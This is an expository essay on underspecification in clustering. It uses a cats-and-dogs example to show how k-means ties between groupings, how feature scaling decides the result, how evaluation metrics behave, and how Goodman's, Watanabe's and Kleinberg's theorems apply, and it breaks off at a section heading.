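# Underspecification in Unsupervised Learning: Why One Dataset Can Have Several Valid Clusterings, and How to Guide the Choice

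## One set of animals, two correct groupings

Unsupervised learning is machine learning from data that has no labels giving the right answers. In supervised learning, people provide those labels. For example, a program receives thousands of photographs marked "cat" or "dog" and learns to label new ones. Without labels, the program can use only the regularities in the photographs themselves. The most common unsupervised task is clustering, which means dividing a collection into groups of similar items. The resulting division is also called a clustering. Marketers cluster customers, biologists cluster genes, and some search engines have clustered their results to make them easier to browse.

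Jain (2009), in *Data clustering*, surveyed half a century of clustering methods and gave a working definition in which clustering starts from a representation of the objects and finds K groups, such that objects in the same group are similar and objects in different groups are not. A representation is the list of numbers a model uses to describe an object. Two objects count as similar when the distance between their lists is short. The definition does not specify which numbers belong in the list. Domany (2002), in *Cluster Analysis of Gene Expression Data*, called the clustering problem "clearly ill posed", meaning that its statement does not determine an answer, partly because nobody has defined "more similar".

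Domany also offers a case in which this hardly matters. A child who has never seen a giraffe or a zebra looks through many pictures of both, without instruction, and notices the length of each neck and the shape of the markings. Plotted on those two measurements, the animals form two clouds, and the child will realise that there are two kinds of animal. Long necks come with one kind of coat and short necks with the other, so sorting by either feature produces the same groups. The choice of feature becomes a problem when two features would divide the animals differently.

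Suppose we have 25 photographs each of white cats, black cats, white dogs and black dogs, and we describe each animal by two numbers. The first gives its species (−1 for a cat, +1 for a dog) and the second gives its colour (−1 for black, +1 for white). On a graph, the 100 animals fall on the four corners of a square with sides 2 units long, with 25 animals at each corner. Knowing an animal's species doesn't help predict its colour. We then ask a program to divide the animals into two groups.

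### What k-means does with the square

The best-known method for the job is k-means, which several researchers invented independently in the 1950s and 1960s and which remains in wide use. The k stands for the number of groups, and the user has to choose it. Each group has a centre, the average position of its members. The procedure is short:

1. Pick k starting centres, for instance the positions of two animals drawn at random.
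2. Assign every animal to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average position of the animals now in its group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no animal changes group.

These steps push down an objective, the general term for the quantity a learning procedure tries to make as small or as large as possible. The objective of k-means is the mean squared distance from an animal to the centre of its group:

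$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\sum_{i \in C_k} \lVert x_i - \mu_k \rVert^2$$

Here N is the number of animals, $x_i$ is the position of animal i, and $\mu_k$ is the centre of group $C_k$. Jain writes the objective as a sum, but dividing by N does not change how groupings rank. By Pythagoras, a squared distance is the squared difference in species plus the squared difference in colour, so we can calculate each axis separately.

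When the animals are grouped by species, the cats' centre lies at species −1, colour 0, halfway between the white cats and the black ones. Every cat matches its centre in species and misses it by 1 in colour, giving a squared error of 1² = 1. The same is true of the dogs, so the mean is 1.00 per animal. Grouping by colour also gives a mean of 1.00, because every animal then matches its centre in colour and misses it by 1 in species. One can read these figures as prediction errors, as in the textbook section *10.3 Unsupervised Learning*, where each cluster predicts the features of its members and the best clustering has the smallest error. Someone who knows only that an animal is in the cat group can tell its species but not its colour. The reverse is true for the colour groups, and the objective weights errors in the two features equally.

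The other divisions give a higher mean squared distance. If the white cats are grouped with the black dogs, and the black cats with the white dogs, both centres fall in the middle of the square. Every animal is then 1 away from its centre on both axes, so the mean is 2.00, the same as with all hundred animals in one group. If one corner is separated from the other three, its animals have a squared distance of 0, but the other three corners have squared distances of 20/9, 20/9 and 8/9 from their shared centre, and the mean over all four corners is 1.33. Together with the two correct groupings, these are all seven ways of dividing four corners into two groups. Splitting the animals within a corner never helps either, because assigning them all to the nearer centre (or to either one, if the centres are equally near) and then recomputing the centres lowers the total.

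So exactly two answers tie for best. This is a small example of underspecification, in which several solutions meet the objective about equally well but differ on cases the user cares about.

Any other clustering method whose objective depends only on these distances would also score the two splits equally. Reflecting the square across its diagonal swaps species and colour but leaves the same number of animals at each corner and the same distances between them.

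The result of k-means therefore depends on its starting centres. If they fall on a white cat and a white dog, the black animals join their own species and the run ends with the species split. If they fall on a white cat and a black cat, it ends with the colour split. If they fall on a white cat and a black dog, the other two kinds are equally far from both centres, so the outcome depends on how the program breaks ties. If both kinds join the white cats' group, the run stops with three kinds in one group and one in the other, because every animal is already nearest to its own group's centre. This grouping has a squared error of 1.33. Jain gives the usual remedy, which is to run the method from many starting points and keep the result with the smallest squared error. This rules out the three-against-one grouping but cannot choose between the species and colour splits, which both have a squared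 error of 1.00.

The example has two correct groupings because it asks for two groups, although the data plainly contain four. If we ask for four, the best grouping is unique, with a centre on each corner and a squared error of zero. If we ask for three, four different groupings tie for the lowest squared error, 0.50, each merging one pair of neighbouring corners. The objective cannot settle how many groups to ask for because, as Jain points out, the squared error keeps falling as the number of groups rises, so the user must fix the number first. Some algorithms don't need this number. DBSCAN, which *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) presents alongside k-means, looks for dense regions of any shape. On the square it would return either four groups or one, depending on the radius within which it counts animals as neighbours. It would never return two, so it would not help somebody who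 has two shelves to fill.

### A 10% change of scale

Stretch the colour axis by 10%, so that white sits at +1.1 and black at −1.1. The animals are the same animals. The species split now costs 1.1² = 1.21, because the members of each species lie further from their centre along the colour axis. The colour split still costs 1.00, since within a colour group only species varies. Colour wins. Shrink the axis by 10% instead and species wins, 0.81 against 1.00. Splitting along an axis removes the spread on that axis and leaves the spread on the other, so the objective favours whichever attribute has the longer scale. Whoever chose the units for colour also chose the grouping, quite possibly without knowing it. (A single unlucky run on the stretched square can still stop at the species split. Only a comparison between runs turns up the lower figure.)

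The same thing happens with ordinary measurements. The blogger TomazTsql (2016), in *Effect of normalization of data*, ran k-means on five people aged either 30 or 50, with heights from 165 to 191 centimetres. With height in centimetres, k-means grouped the three tallest people together and the two shortest together. With height in feet, the squared errors in the post (0.33 and 0.23) match a division by age. In feet, the heights differ by less than one unit while the ages still differ by twenty, so age has far more influence on the grouping. In centimetres, the two groupings are almost equally good, with a total squared error of 527.8 for the height grouping and what would be 534.5 for the age grouping. TomazTsql was testing a textbook's warning that a change of units can lead to a very different clustering, and doubted it after seeing that the scatter plots looked alike, but the k-means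 results support the warning.

Analysts often guard against this by standardising, which rescales every feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The result no longer depends on whether a length was recorded in centimetres or feet. Standardising also gives the typical variation in every feature equal weight, which may not suit the purpose. On the stretched animals, it would restore the original square and bring back the tie. In other cases, it can make the grouping worse. In Wolfram's *6.00 Clustering*, a tutorial on measurements of irises, one flower lies close to its own species in the raw data but is grouped with the wrong species after the software standardises the features by default.

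In *Visualizing Changes in the Structure of Data for Exploratory Feature Selection*, Pampalk, Goebl and Widmer (2003) described 16 animal species by 13 yes-or-no features, some about appearance and others about activity. The animals fell into mammals and birds when the appearance features had a large weight, and into predators and non-predators when the activity features did. Weighting a feature has the same effect as stretching the colour axis. Jain, who retells the experiment, judges the two partitions "equally valid" and leaves users to choose a representation that suits their purpose.

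### Flowers, cards, pasta and two real cats

Everyday collections have the same property. *CoTeMIC* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with photographs of flowers, which can be sorted by species (carnation, petunia, poinsettia, rose) or by blossom colour. Its test collections include playing cards, which can be sorted by number or suit, and fruit, which can be sorted by species or colour. *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery* (Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2023) describes a supermarket that has labels for its spaghetti and penne and wants a model to recognise macaroni and fusilli as further shapes. The model could instead group the products by packaging colour, which would also be a valid taxonomy. Researchers were already studying data with "several valid groupings" by 2011, when Müller, Günnemann and colleagues organised a second workshop on the subject (*2nd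 MultiClust Workshop*).

People do not reliably find the intended grouping either. An instructor writing on HackerNoon describes a class exercise, given about fifty times, mostly to Google staff, in which the audience sorts six unlabelled photographs of cats into two groups. Audiences proposed sitting and standing, or photographs with and without a visible wooden floor. The photographs showed the instructor's own two cats, and the instructor cared only about separating one cat from the other. Only one audience noticed that grouping. This is an anecdote, not a controlled experiment, but an inability to tell the cats apart does not explain the result, since the instructor expected the same people to find the task easy once the photographs were labelled with names.

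### Marking a grouping against an answer key

To test a clustering method, researchers run it on data without the labels for their intended grouping, then score how closely the result matches those labels. Two scores are common.

Clustering accuracy has to deal with the fact that the groups come back with arbitrary names, "group 1" and "group 2". The scorer considers every way of pairing groups with the key's categories, keeps the pairing that gets the most items right, and reports the share of items right under it. In the notation of Vaze and colleagues,

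$$\mathrm{ACC} = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_i = \pi(y_i)\}$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the group that item i landed in, $y_i$ is its category in the key, and $\pi$ runs over the possible pairings. Ten groups allow more than three million pairings, so in practice a standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best one without trying them all.

Normalised mutual information (NMI) comes from information theory and needs no pairing. It measures how much the knowledge of an item's group reduces uncertainty about its category in the key:

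$$I(G;Y) = \sum_{g,y} p(g,y)\,\log\frac{p(g,y)}{p(g)\,p(y)}, \qquad \mathrm{NMI} = \frac{2\,I(G;Y)}{H(G)+H(Y)}$$

Here p(g,y) is the share of items that are in both group g and category y, and H is the entropy, which measures the uncertainty in the groups or the categories taken alone. For the groups, it is $H(G) = -\sum_g p(g)\log p(g)$. The score runs from 0, when the groups carry no information about the categories, to 1, when the groups match the categories exactly. Some researchers divide by the geometric mean of the two entropies instead, which gives the same score when the groups and the categories each split the items into equal halves.

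A method that separates the cats from the dogs without error gets the lowest possible accuracy and NMI when it is scored against colour labels. Its cat group contains 25 white animals and 25 black ones, and so does its dog group. If "cats" is paired with "white", the 25 white cats and 25 black dogs count as correct, and if "cats" is paired with "black", the other 50 animals do, so accuracy is 50% either way. With two groups, accuracy cannot fall below 50%, because swapping the pairing turns every wrong answer into a right one. NMI is 0 because each of the four combinations of group and colour contains a quarter of the animals, and ¼ = ½ × ½, so every logarithm in the formula is log 1.

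| Grouping | Cost on the square | Cost, colour stretched 10% | Marked against species (accuracy, NMI) | Marked against colour (accuracy, NMI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats / dogs | 1.00 | 1.21 | 100%, 1 | 50%, 0 |
| White / black | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50%, 0 | 100%, 1 |
| One corner / the other three | 1.33 | 1.47 | 75%, 0.34 | 75%, 0.34 |
| White cats and black dogs / black cats and white dogs | 2.00 | 2.21 | 50%, 0 | 50%, 0 |

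The species split and the crossed split score the same against the colour key, although the species split is one of the two best answers and the crossed split is as bad as no division. A researcher with only the colour key cannot tell a method that found a different pattern from one that found nothing. A second key distinguishes them, which is why Vaze and colleagues built an image collection with four independent keys: shape, texture, colour and number of objects. They add that no representation, however good, would let unsupervised clustering do well on all four, because a method that returns one clustering can match only one of them.

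## What counts as underspecification and what does not

The species split and the colour split tie at exactly 1.00 because each corner of the square holds exactly 25 animals. Suppose the photographer instead brings 27 white cats and 23 black ones, with the dogs as before. The k-means objective is now 0.997 for the species split and 0.998 for the colour split, so k-means has a single best answer, although the change has no bearing on which grouping the user wanted. *Clustering Stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) points out that natural data are rarely perfectly symmetric, so the k-means objective usually has only one lowest point, whatever number of groups the user asks for. A definition of underspecification limited to exact ties would therefore exclude almost all real cases.

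### The solution set

Let H be the collection of candidate answers, which for k-means means every way of dividing the animals into two groups. Let L(h; D) be the value of the objective for candidate h on data D, where lower is better. The solution set contains every candidate whose value lies within a margin ε (epsilon) of the best:

$$S_\varepsilon = \{\,h \in H : L(h;D) \le \min_{h' \in H} L(h';D) + \varepsilon\,\}$$

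A task is underspecified for a purpose when members of this set differ on cases that matter for that purpose. Anyone who calls a task underspecified needs to state both the margin and the purpose.

On the original square, a margin of 0 allows two groupings. A margin of 0.05 allows 202: the two splits and the 200 groupings that put a single animal on the wrong side of one of them, each with an objective value of 1.04. A margin of 1 allows every possible division, which makes the term "underspecification" meaningless. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) treats the right margin as dependent on the application. A sensible minimum is the size of the differences that arise from chance in sampling, such as the 0.002 above, because a smaller margin would hide a real ambiguity.

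An absolute margin also depends on units. If we halve the unit of both features, every objective value quadruples. *Data Driven Resource Allocation for Distributed Learning* (2015) avoids this with a ratio. It admits every clustering whose objective value is at most (1 + α) times the lowest. With the colour axis stretched by 10%, the species split's value is 21% higher than the colour split's, so α = 0.25 admits both and α = 0.1 admits only colour. The ratio doesn't help when the lowest value is zero, as it is with four groups.

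Whether a task is underspecified also depends on its purpose. A shelter that buys different food for cats and dogs needs the species split, while a photographer who sets the exposure by coat needs the colour split. A driver who wants 50 animals in each of two vans can use either split, so for the driver the task is not underspecified, even though the data, objective and margin are the same. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) likewise leaves users to define when two models are "competing" and when their predictions are "conflicting". In its illustration, two classifiers give the same yes-or-no answer for every example, but one puts the risk for one example at 9.3% and the other puts it at 40.0%. Whether these predictions conflict depends on whether anyone will read the percentages.

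### From supervised pipelines to data without labels

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) defined underspecification for supervised learning in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a pipeline, the full procedure for training and validating a predictor, underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors that do equally well on held-out data (labelled examples kept out of training). In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, a summary for general readers, D'Amour and Heller (2021) described underspecification as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces.

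Without labels, we can't compare the accuracy of clusterings, so we compare their objective values instead. We can still test on held-out data by assigning a new batch of animals to the nearest centres and measuring the squared error. But if the batch comes from the same population, both clusterings will again score about 1.00.

The ambiguity can also be much larger than in supervised learning. Two predictors that are each 99% accurate can disagree on at most 2% of the test examples, so they can disagree widely only on cases unlike those in the test set. The species and colour splits, by contrast, disagree on half of the animals in the dataset itself.

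Meilă and Zhang (2021) formalised this in *Distribution free optimality intervals for clustering*. They call a clustering stable when every other clustering with a loss within a stated margin is close to it. They measure distance as the share of items that would have to change groups after the group names are matched as well as possible (one minus the clustering accuracy). The species and colour splits are 0.5 apart, the maximum for two clusterings with two groups each, so neither is stable.

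Checking stability directly would mean listing every clustering, and a hundred animals can be divided into two groups in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways. Meilă and Zhang instead represent a clustering as a table with an entry for each pair of items, then enlarge the set of permitted tables so that a standard solver can search it. The solver finds the table farthest from the given clustering whose loss is no worse. Since the enlarged set includes every real clustering, no clustering with an equal or lower loss can be farther away than that table. In one of their examples this limit was 0.01% of the points, which was less than one point, so the given clustering had to be the best possible. A large limit is inconclusive, because the table may not correspond to any real clustering.

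Most researchers instead retrain the model many times, which takes less computation. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cautions that retraining finds only the near-optimal models that the chosen training procedure can reach. For example, if k-means always starts from a white cat and a white dog, it returns the species split every time, even though the colour split is also in the solution set.

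### Renamed groups and finer groups

Some disagreements between two runs are not underspecification. Group names are arbitrary, so two runs that both separate the cats from the dogs can swap the names and appear to disagree about every animal. Once the names are matched as well as possible, the distance between these runs is 0, but the distance between grouping by species and grouping by colour is still 0.5.

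Groupings can also differ in fineness. Suppose the cats are Siamese and Persians and the dogs are beagles and poodles. If one method returns the four breeds and another returns the two species, the results don't conflict, because anyone who knows an animal's breed knows its species. The groupings are nested if a cross-table shows every breed falling wholly inside one species. Species and colour are not nested, since their cross-table has 25 animals in each of its four cells. NMI can mislead for nested groupings, since four equal-sized breeds score only 0.67 against two equal-sized species even though the groupings don't conflict.

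Two different groupings with the same number of groups can never be nested, so once the user has fixed the number, nesting cannot explain why the groupings differ. Asking for more groups does not always solve the problem either. The four corners of the square nest inside both the species split and the colour split, but somebody who must merge them into two groups still has to choose between species and colour.

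### Bad runs and bad objectives

Double the colour scale, so that white sits at +2 and black at −2. The colour split still costs 1.00 and the species split now costs 4.00. K-means can nevertheless return the species split if it starts from a white cat and a white dog. This is a poor local optimum, a grouping that the procedure cannot improve by its own steps although a better one exists. It may even be the grouping the user wanted, which makes the bad run easy to miss. The usual remedy of many starts also serves as the test, because a poor local optimum has a visibly worse value and tied solutions do not. (For most clustering objectives nobody can in general prove that the lowest value found is the lowest there is, so the comparison is with the best known.)

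Suppose the user of these doubled data wants to group them by species, and runs k-means from enough starts to find the true minimum. K-means returns the colour split, which has an objective value of 1.00, compared with 4.00 for the species split. The species split is therefore outside the solution set at any margin below 3. The task is fully specified, but the specification is wrong. The user can detect this by computing the objective value of the intended grouping, or of a labelled sample of it. If that value is far from the best, further runs won't help, and the user must change the features or the objective.

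Checking whether runs agree would not have revealed the error. Von Luxburg describes a user who asks for two groups from data with three clusters, two of them close together. If the clusters were cats, dogs and horses, for example, k-means might put the cats and dogs together every time. That result is stable, but it doesn't help someone who wanted cats in one group and everything else in the other.

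### When the wrong feature predicts better

A similar failure occurs in supervised learning when the labels are correct but the examples are unrepresentative. Suppose a shelter photographs every cat on a red blanket and every dog on grass, and one photograph in twenty is too blurred to show the animal's shape. A predictor that uses the background scores 100%, while one that uses the animal's shape scores about 97.5% because it can only guess on the blurred photographs. The background is a spurious feature, meaning one that correlates with the intended feature in the training data but not in general. Because it predicts better in training, a procedure that picks the most accurate predictor will pick the wrong one.

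D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures caused by a structural mismatch between the training data and the conditions of use. The shelter example has such a mismatch, because animals photographed elsewhere will not be on the shelter's blankets or grass.

If none of the shelter's photographs were blurred, both predictors would score 100%, and the task would be underspecified. To tell the two situations apart, one can crop out the background, retrain, and check whether accuracy drops on held-out pictures cropped the same way. A clear drop suggests a structural failure, and no drop suggests underspecification. D'Amour and Heller train several predictors that differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training, and look for variation between them on new kinds of data. Their method can be used without suspecting a particular feature.

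Variation between seeds is good evidence of underspecification, but a lack of variation is only weak evidence against it, because the seeds may all share an inductive bias, a preference that comes from the learner rather than the data. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 60,000 images of handwritten digits in which ink hue correlated with digit size. The networks made no errors on held-out images. When the researchers edited single digits, the networks disagreed with shape-based labels 26% of the time, as often as hue-based labels did. Shape and hue fitted the training images equally well, so the fault was not structural.

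### Small samples

In the earlier example with the colour axis stretched by 10%, the colour split is better in the population. But a batch of sixteen animals might contain six white cats, six white dogs, two black cats and two black dogs. Coat colour varies less in this batch, so the species split scores better, at 0.91 against 1.00 (lower is better). In another batch, the colour split would score better. The results differ because the batches are too small, which we can check by drawing larger ones and seeing whether the difference fades.

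Von Luxburg reviews a theorem that makes the test exact for an idealised k-means that always finds the best grouping. Instability here is the average distance between the groupings of two independent samples. As the samples grow, instability falls to zero if the objective for the whole population has one lowest point, and stays above zero if it has several. On the unstretched square, k-means is equally likely to split a large sample by species or by colour. The groupings of two samples therefore differ half the time, and the distance between them is 0.5 when they do, so instability settles at 0.25. Von Luxburg's opening figure shows a similar case, in which an algorithm asked for two groups splits four clusters sometimes horizontally and sometimes vertically.

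The theorem is less helpful for near-ties, because with enough data a unique best clustering is chosen every time, however small its lead. Meilă and Zhang cover near-ties by also considering clusterings that score within a margin of the best. They prove that if a very different clustering falls within that margin on the population, one will very probably also do so on a large sample, once the margin allows for sampling error.

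### Identifiability and the Rashomon effect

Statisticians call a model identifiable when unlimited data would determine it uniquely. *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several ways in which this can fail. In parameter non-identifiability, different internal settings produce the same behaviour, as when two groups swap names. This does not affect the model's current answers, but it can affect how the model responds to further training. *Position* also introduces the term ε-non-identifiability for a case closer to underspecification, in which a single best model exists but models almost as good lack some property that it has.

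In supervised learning, the solution set is also called the Rashomon set. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), the statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect in 2001 after Akira Kurosawa's film, in which four views of one murder yield several reasonable explanations and no single truth. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020) uses the term predictive multiplicity for cases where competing models make conflicting predictions. *The Impact of Stochasticity* adds that near-optimal models can differ in the features they rely on, as the blanket reader and the animal reader do even though they agree on every photograph.

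*Amazing Things* treats a large Rashomon set as an opportunity rather than a problem, since a user with many equally accurate models can pick one that people can understand. *The Rashomon Effect for Visualizing High-Dimensional Data* (2026) applies the idea to a task without labels, drawing data with many features as a flat map. Users can align the map's axes with concepts they choose. If a concept conflicts with the natural layout, the objective rises, so users can tell whether they are choosing among good maps or forcing a bad one. The same set of models becomes a case of underspecification when the user needs a particular model and the procedure has no way to select it.

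### Goodman's "grue"

Philosophers of science have long argued that evidence underdetermines theory, meaning that incompatible theories can fit every observation made so far. Nelson Goodman gave the hardest version of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims imply different colors for every emerald first examined afterwards.

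The same trick works with the animals. Let a "cog" be a cat photographed before 2050 or a dog photographed later. Sorting today's photographs into cogs and non-cogs gives the same clusters as sorting them by species, and so the same objective value, but from 2050 the two rules sort every new animal in opposite ways. Neither a margin nor more photographs taken before 2050 can distinguish the two rules. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove similarly that, for causal models, if a source of data never produces the deciding cases, collecting more data from it cannot remove the risk of error.

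Goodman argued that whether a definition has to mention a date depends on which terms one starts with, so the date in the definition of "cog" does not show that the category is artificial. His term "bleen" reverses the colours in "grue" and covers things examined before the date that are blue and all other things that are green. Someone brought up on "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise, and would find "green" artificial. Goodman's solution was to prefer terms that people have used successfully in past predictions, which he called entrenched. Whether a term is entrenched depends on the history of a language, so it cannot be determined by examining the emeralds.

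If H may contain any rule, then every task that concerns future cases is underspecified, and the term no longer distinguishes one such task from another. We therefore need to state H as well. K-means restricts H by design. Without a date among the features, it cannot express "cog". Even with one, two centres divide the space by a single straight cut, while "cog" needs cats and dogs to change sides at the date. Khanzadeh and colleagues accept a similar limit in their method for certifying that models agree. The method tries out changes on the real system and discards candidate models that predict the wrong outcome, until no permitted change below a set cost can distinguish the remaining models. The guarantee covers only those changes, and holds only if the true model was among the original candidates.

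## Theorems on why data alone do not fix the grouping

Three theorems formalise this difficulty, each for a different choice that the data do not determine: which properties count towards similarity, how a method turns distances into groups, and which axes a learner uses to describe its observations. The choice between species and colour is mostly of the first kind, because the distances between the animals usually determine the grouping.

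### The ugly duckling theorem

In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe asked how similar two objects are if nobody has decided beforehand which of their properties matter. One natural measure is the number of classes they share. Watanabe counted every possible set of objects as a class, whether or not a language has a word for it. With n distinct objects there are 2ⁿ such sets, since each object is either in or out. A set that contains two particular objects can include or exclude each of the other n − 2, so any two objects share 2ⁿ⁻² classes. A duckling therefore shares as many classes with a swan as one swan shares with another, which is why the result is called the ugly duckling theorem.

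With one animal of each kind, n = 4 and there are 16 sets. The white cat and the black cat appear together in four of them: the pair alone, the pair with the white dog, the pair with the black dog, and all four animals. The white cat and the black dog, which differ in both species and colour, also appear together in four: the pair alone, the pair with either of the other animals, and all four animals. With all 100 photographs, two white cats in almost the same pose appear together in 2⁹⁸ sets, and so do a white cat and a black dog.

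The only part of this argument open to objection is the premise that all subsets count equally. People use the class "cats" but have no use for "the white cat, the black cat and the black dog". If we allow only the classes cats, dogs, white animals and black animals, the white cat shares one class with the black cat, one with the white dog and none with the black dog. It is now least like the black dog, but still equally like the other two. We need weights to break the tie. If a shared species counts 2 and a shared colour counts 1, the white cat is more like the black cat, and if we swap the weights, it is more like the white dog. The psychologists Medin, Goldstone and Gentner made the same point in 1993 with a barber's pole, which resembles a zebra more than a horse does if "striped" has enough weight.

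Which four classes to admit isn't obvious either. One could call an animal "matched" if it is a white cat or a black dog. White animals are then the matched cats and the unmatched dogs, so whether "white" or "matched" looks contrived depends on which term one starts with, as with Goodman's "green" and "grue". One can build all 16 sets with "and", "or" and "not" from either "cat" and "white" or "cat" and "matched", which is why Watanabe counted every subset.

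Imafuku (2025), in *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work*, drops the equal weights in favour of simplicity. Each computer program that generates a class gets a weight of $e^{-\beta \ell}$, where ℓ is the program's length and β is an adjustable number. If β is 0, all programs count equally and the objects become indistinguishable again. If β is very large, only the shortest programs matter, and two objects are similar when a short program can produce one from the other. The weighting is less arbitrary than one chosen by hand, but program length depends on the programming language. A language with a one-word command for coat colour and none for species would favour colour. (A change of language alters every length by at most a fixed amount, but for descriptions as short as these the fixed amount can decide the matter.)

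The theorem therefore shows only that similarity is uninformative until somebody weights the properties, not that all groupings are equally good. In the k-means examples, the user had already set the weights by choosing two features and a scale for each.

### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Suppose, then, that somebody has fixed the weights, so that every pair of animals has a definite distance. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered what a method should do from there. The method takes a table of distances d and returns a partition f(d), meaning a division of the items into non-overlapping groups. It also decides how many groups there are. Kleinberg set out three requirements:

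- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same positive number does not change the result, so f(αd) = f(d). A switch from centimetres to inches should not move an animal to another group.
- **Richness:** for every partition of the items, there is some table of distances for which the method returns it.
- **Consistency:** if we take the method's result, shorten distances within its groups and lengthen distances between them, the method returns the same groups again.

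No method can satisfy all three. The proof relies on nested groupings, such as a division by species and a finer division by breed. Suppose that a scale-invariant and consistent method can return either of these, given suitable distances. By consistency, any table that separates the species more sharply than the original one also gives the species division. So there are two thresholds such that the method returns species whenever all distances within a species are at most the lower threshold and all distances between species are at least the upper one. Another two thresholds do the same for breeds. Let the thresholds be 1 and 2 in both cases, and consider these distances:

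| | First table | Second table (every distance doubled) |
|---|---|---|
| Animals of the same breed | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Different breeds of the same species | 1 | 2 |
| Different species | 20 | 40 |
| What the method must return | Species | Breeds |

In the first table, animals of the same species are at most 1 apart and animals of different species are 20 apart, so the method groups the animals by species. In the second, animals of the same breed are 0.2 apart and all others are at least 2 apart, so it groups them by breed. But the second table is the first with every distance doubled, and scale invariance requires the same grouping for both. The same argument works for other thresholds if we change the distances, since we can make those within a breed as small as we like.

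It follows that no partition such a method can produce is nested inside another that it can produce. Mathematicians call such a collection of partitions an antichain. Richness requires the method to be able to produce every partition. Even with only two items, the partition that separates them is nested inside the one that groups them together, so the method cannot satisfy richness.

Any two of the requirements are compatible. Kleinberg's examples use single linkage, a method that starts with every item alone and repeatedly joins the two groups whose nearest members are closest. *On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (Kłopotek and Kłopotek, 2018) lists which requirement single linkage violates under each stopping rule. Stopping at a set number of groups violates richness, and stopping at a set distance violates scale-invariance.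 Stopping at a set fraction of the largest distance in the data violates consistency, because moving one group far away raises the cut-off and may cause two other groups to merge.

K-means fails two of the three requirements. It isn't rich, because the user fixes the number of groups, and Kleinberg showed that it isn't consistent. Kłopotek and Kłopotek find it "at least counterintuitive" that the most widely used clustering method does not count as clustering under these axioms.

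### Replies to Kleinberg

Most critics blame the consistency axiom. In *Measures of Clustering Quality*, Ackerman and Ben-David draw six groups and then move them further apart, as the axiom permits, until they form three well-separated pairs. The six groups are as good as before, but three groups now describe the data better. A consistent method that first returned six groups must still return six. *Clustering Redemption* argues that if the points within one group draw together into two tight clumps, it may be more natural to split that group in two, which consistency also forbids.

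Kłopotek and Kłopotek (2022), in *How To Overcome Richness Axiom Fallacy*, tested a change that consistency permits on points drawn from eight bell-shaped clouds. They chose the number of groups for k-means by dividing the improvement from adding each group by the improvement from adding the next. This ratio peaked at eight groups (8.33) before the change and at two groups (7.89) after it, with a smaller peak at four (4.38). They also object to richness because a sample of n animals can show at most n groups, but richness allows a sample twice as large to contain more than n, so we may learn nothing about the structure of the second sample from the first.

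Kleinberg had already tried weaker axioms. One lets the permitted changes split existing groups but not rearrange them. This axiom still conflicts with scale invariance and full richness, but the conflict disappears if the method is not required to be able to produce the partition that puts every item in its own group. The impossibility is therefore sensitive to fairly small changes in the axioms.

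#### Scoring groupings instead of choosing one

Ackerman and Ben-David applied the idea behind consistency to quality measures, which score how good a clustering of a given dataset is. Consistency then requires only that a clustering's score not fall when distances within its clusters shrink and distances between them grow. Another clustering's score may rise more and overtake it. In this form, the three axioms no longer conflict.

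One of their measures, weakest link, is the longest unavoidable hop when moving from animal to animal within a group, divided by the shortest distance between two groups. A lower score is better. On the square with one animal at each corner, the species and colour splits both score 2/2 = 1. With the colour axis stretched by 10%, the colour split scores 2/2.2 = 0.91 and the species split scores 2.2/2 = 1.10.

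Every measure that satisfies Ackerman and Ben-David's axioms gives the two splits of the square the same score. They add a fourth axiom under which the score cannot depend on which item is which, so two clusterings must score the same if a rearrangement that preserves all distances turns one into the other. The reflection that swaps species and colour on the square is such a rearrangement.

#### Fixing the number of groups

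A user who supplies the number of groups avoids Kleinberg's contradiction, because two different partitions with the same number of groups cannot be nested. *A Uniqueness Theorem for Clustering* (Zadeh and Ben-David, 2009) replaces richness with the requirement that a method be able to produce every partition into exactly k groups. Single linkage and min-sum clustering, which minimises the total distance between items in the same group, both satisfy all three of the resulting axioms, so the axioms are compatible but don't determine a method.

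Zadeh and Ben-David add two further properties to single out one method. The clustering may depend only on the order of the distances from shortest to longest, and it must be the same for any two datasets with the same minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the items. They prove that single linkage is the only method with all these properties. They do not expect every clustering method to have the second property, which suits data in which items descend from one another by small changes, such as DNA sequences or folk tales that people have copied many times. In such data, a chain of close relatives should stay together even if its ends differ greatly.

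The method is unique, but its result still depends on the distances. If the colour axis is stretched by 10%, single linkage first joins animals of the same colour, and if the axis is shrunk by 10%, it first joins animals of the same species. On the original square, all four sides tie for the shortest link. If single linkage breaks ties at random and stops at two groups, it groups the animals by species with probability 1/6, by colour with probability 1/6, and separates one corner from the other three with probability 2/3.

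#### Returning a hierarchy

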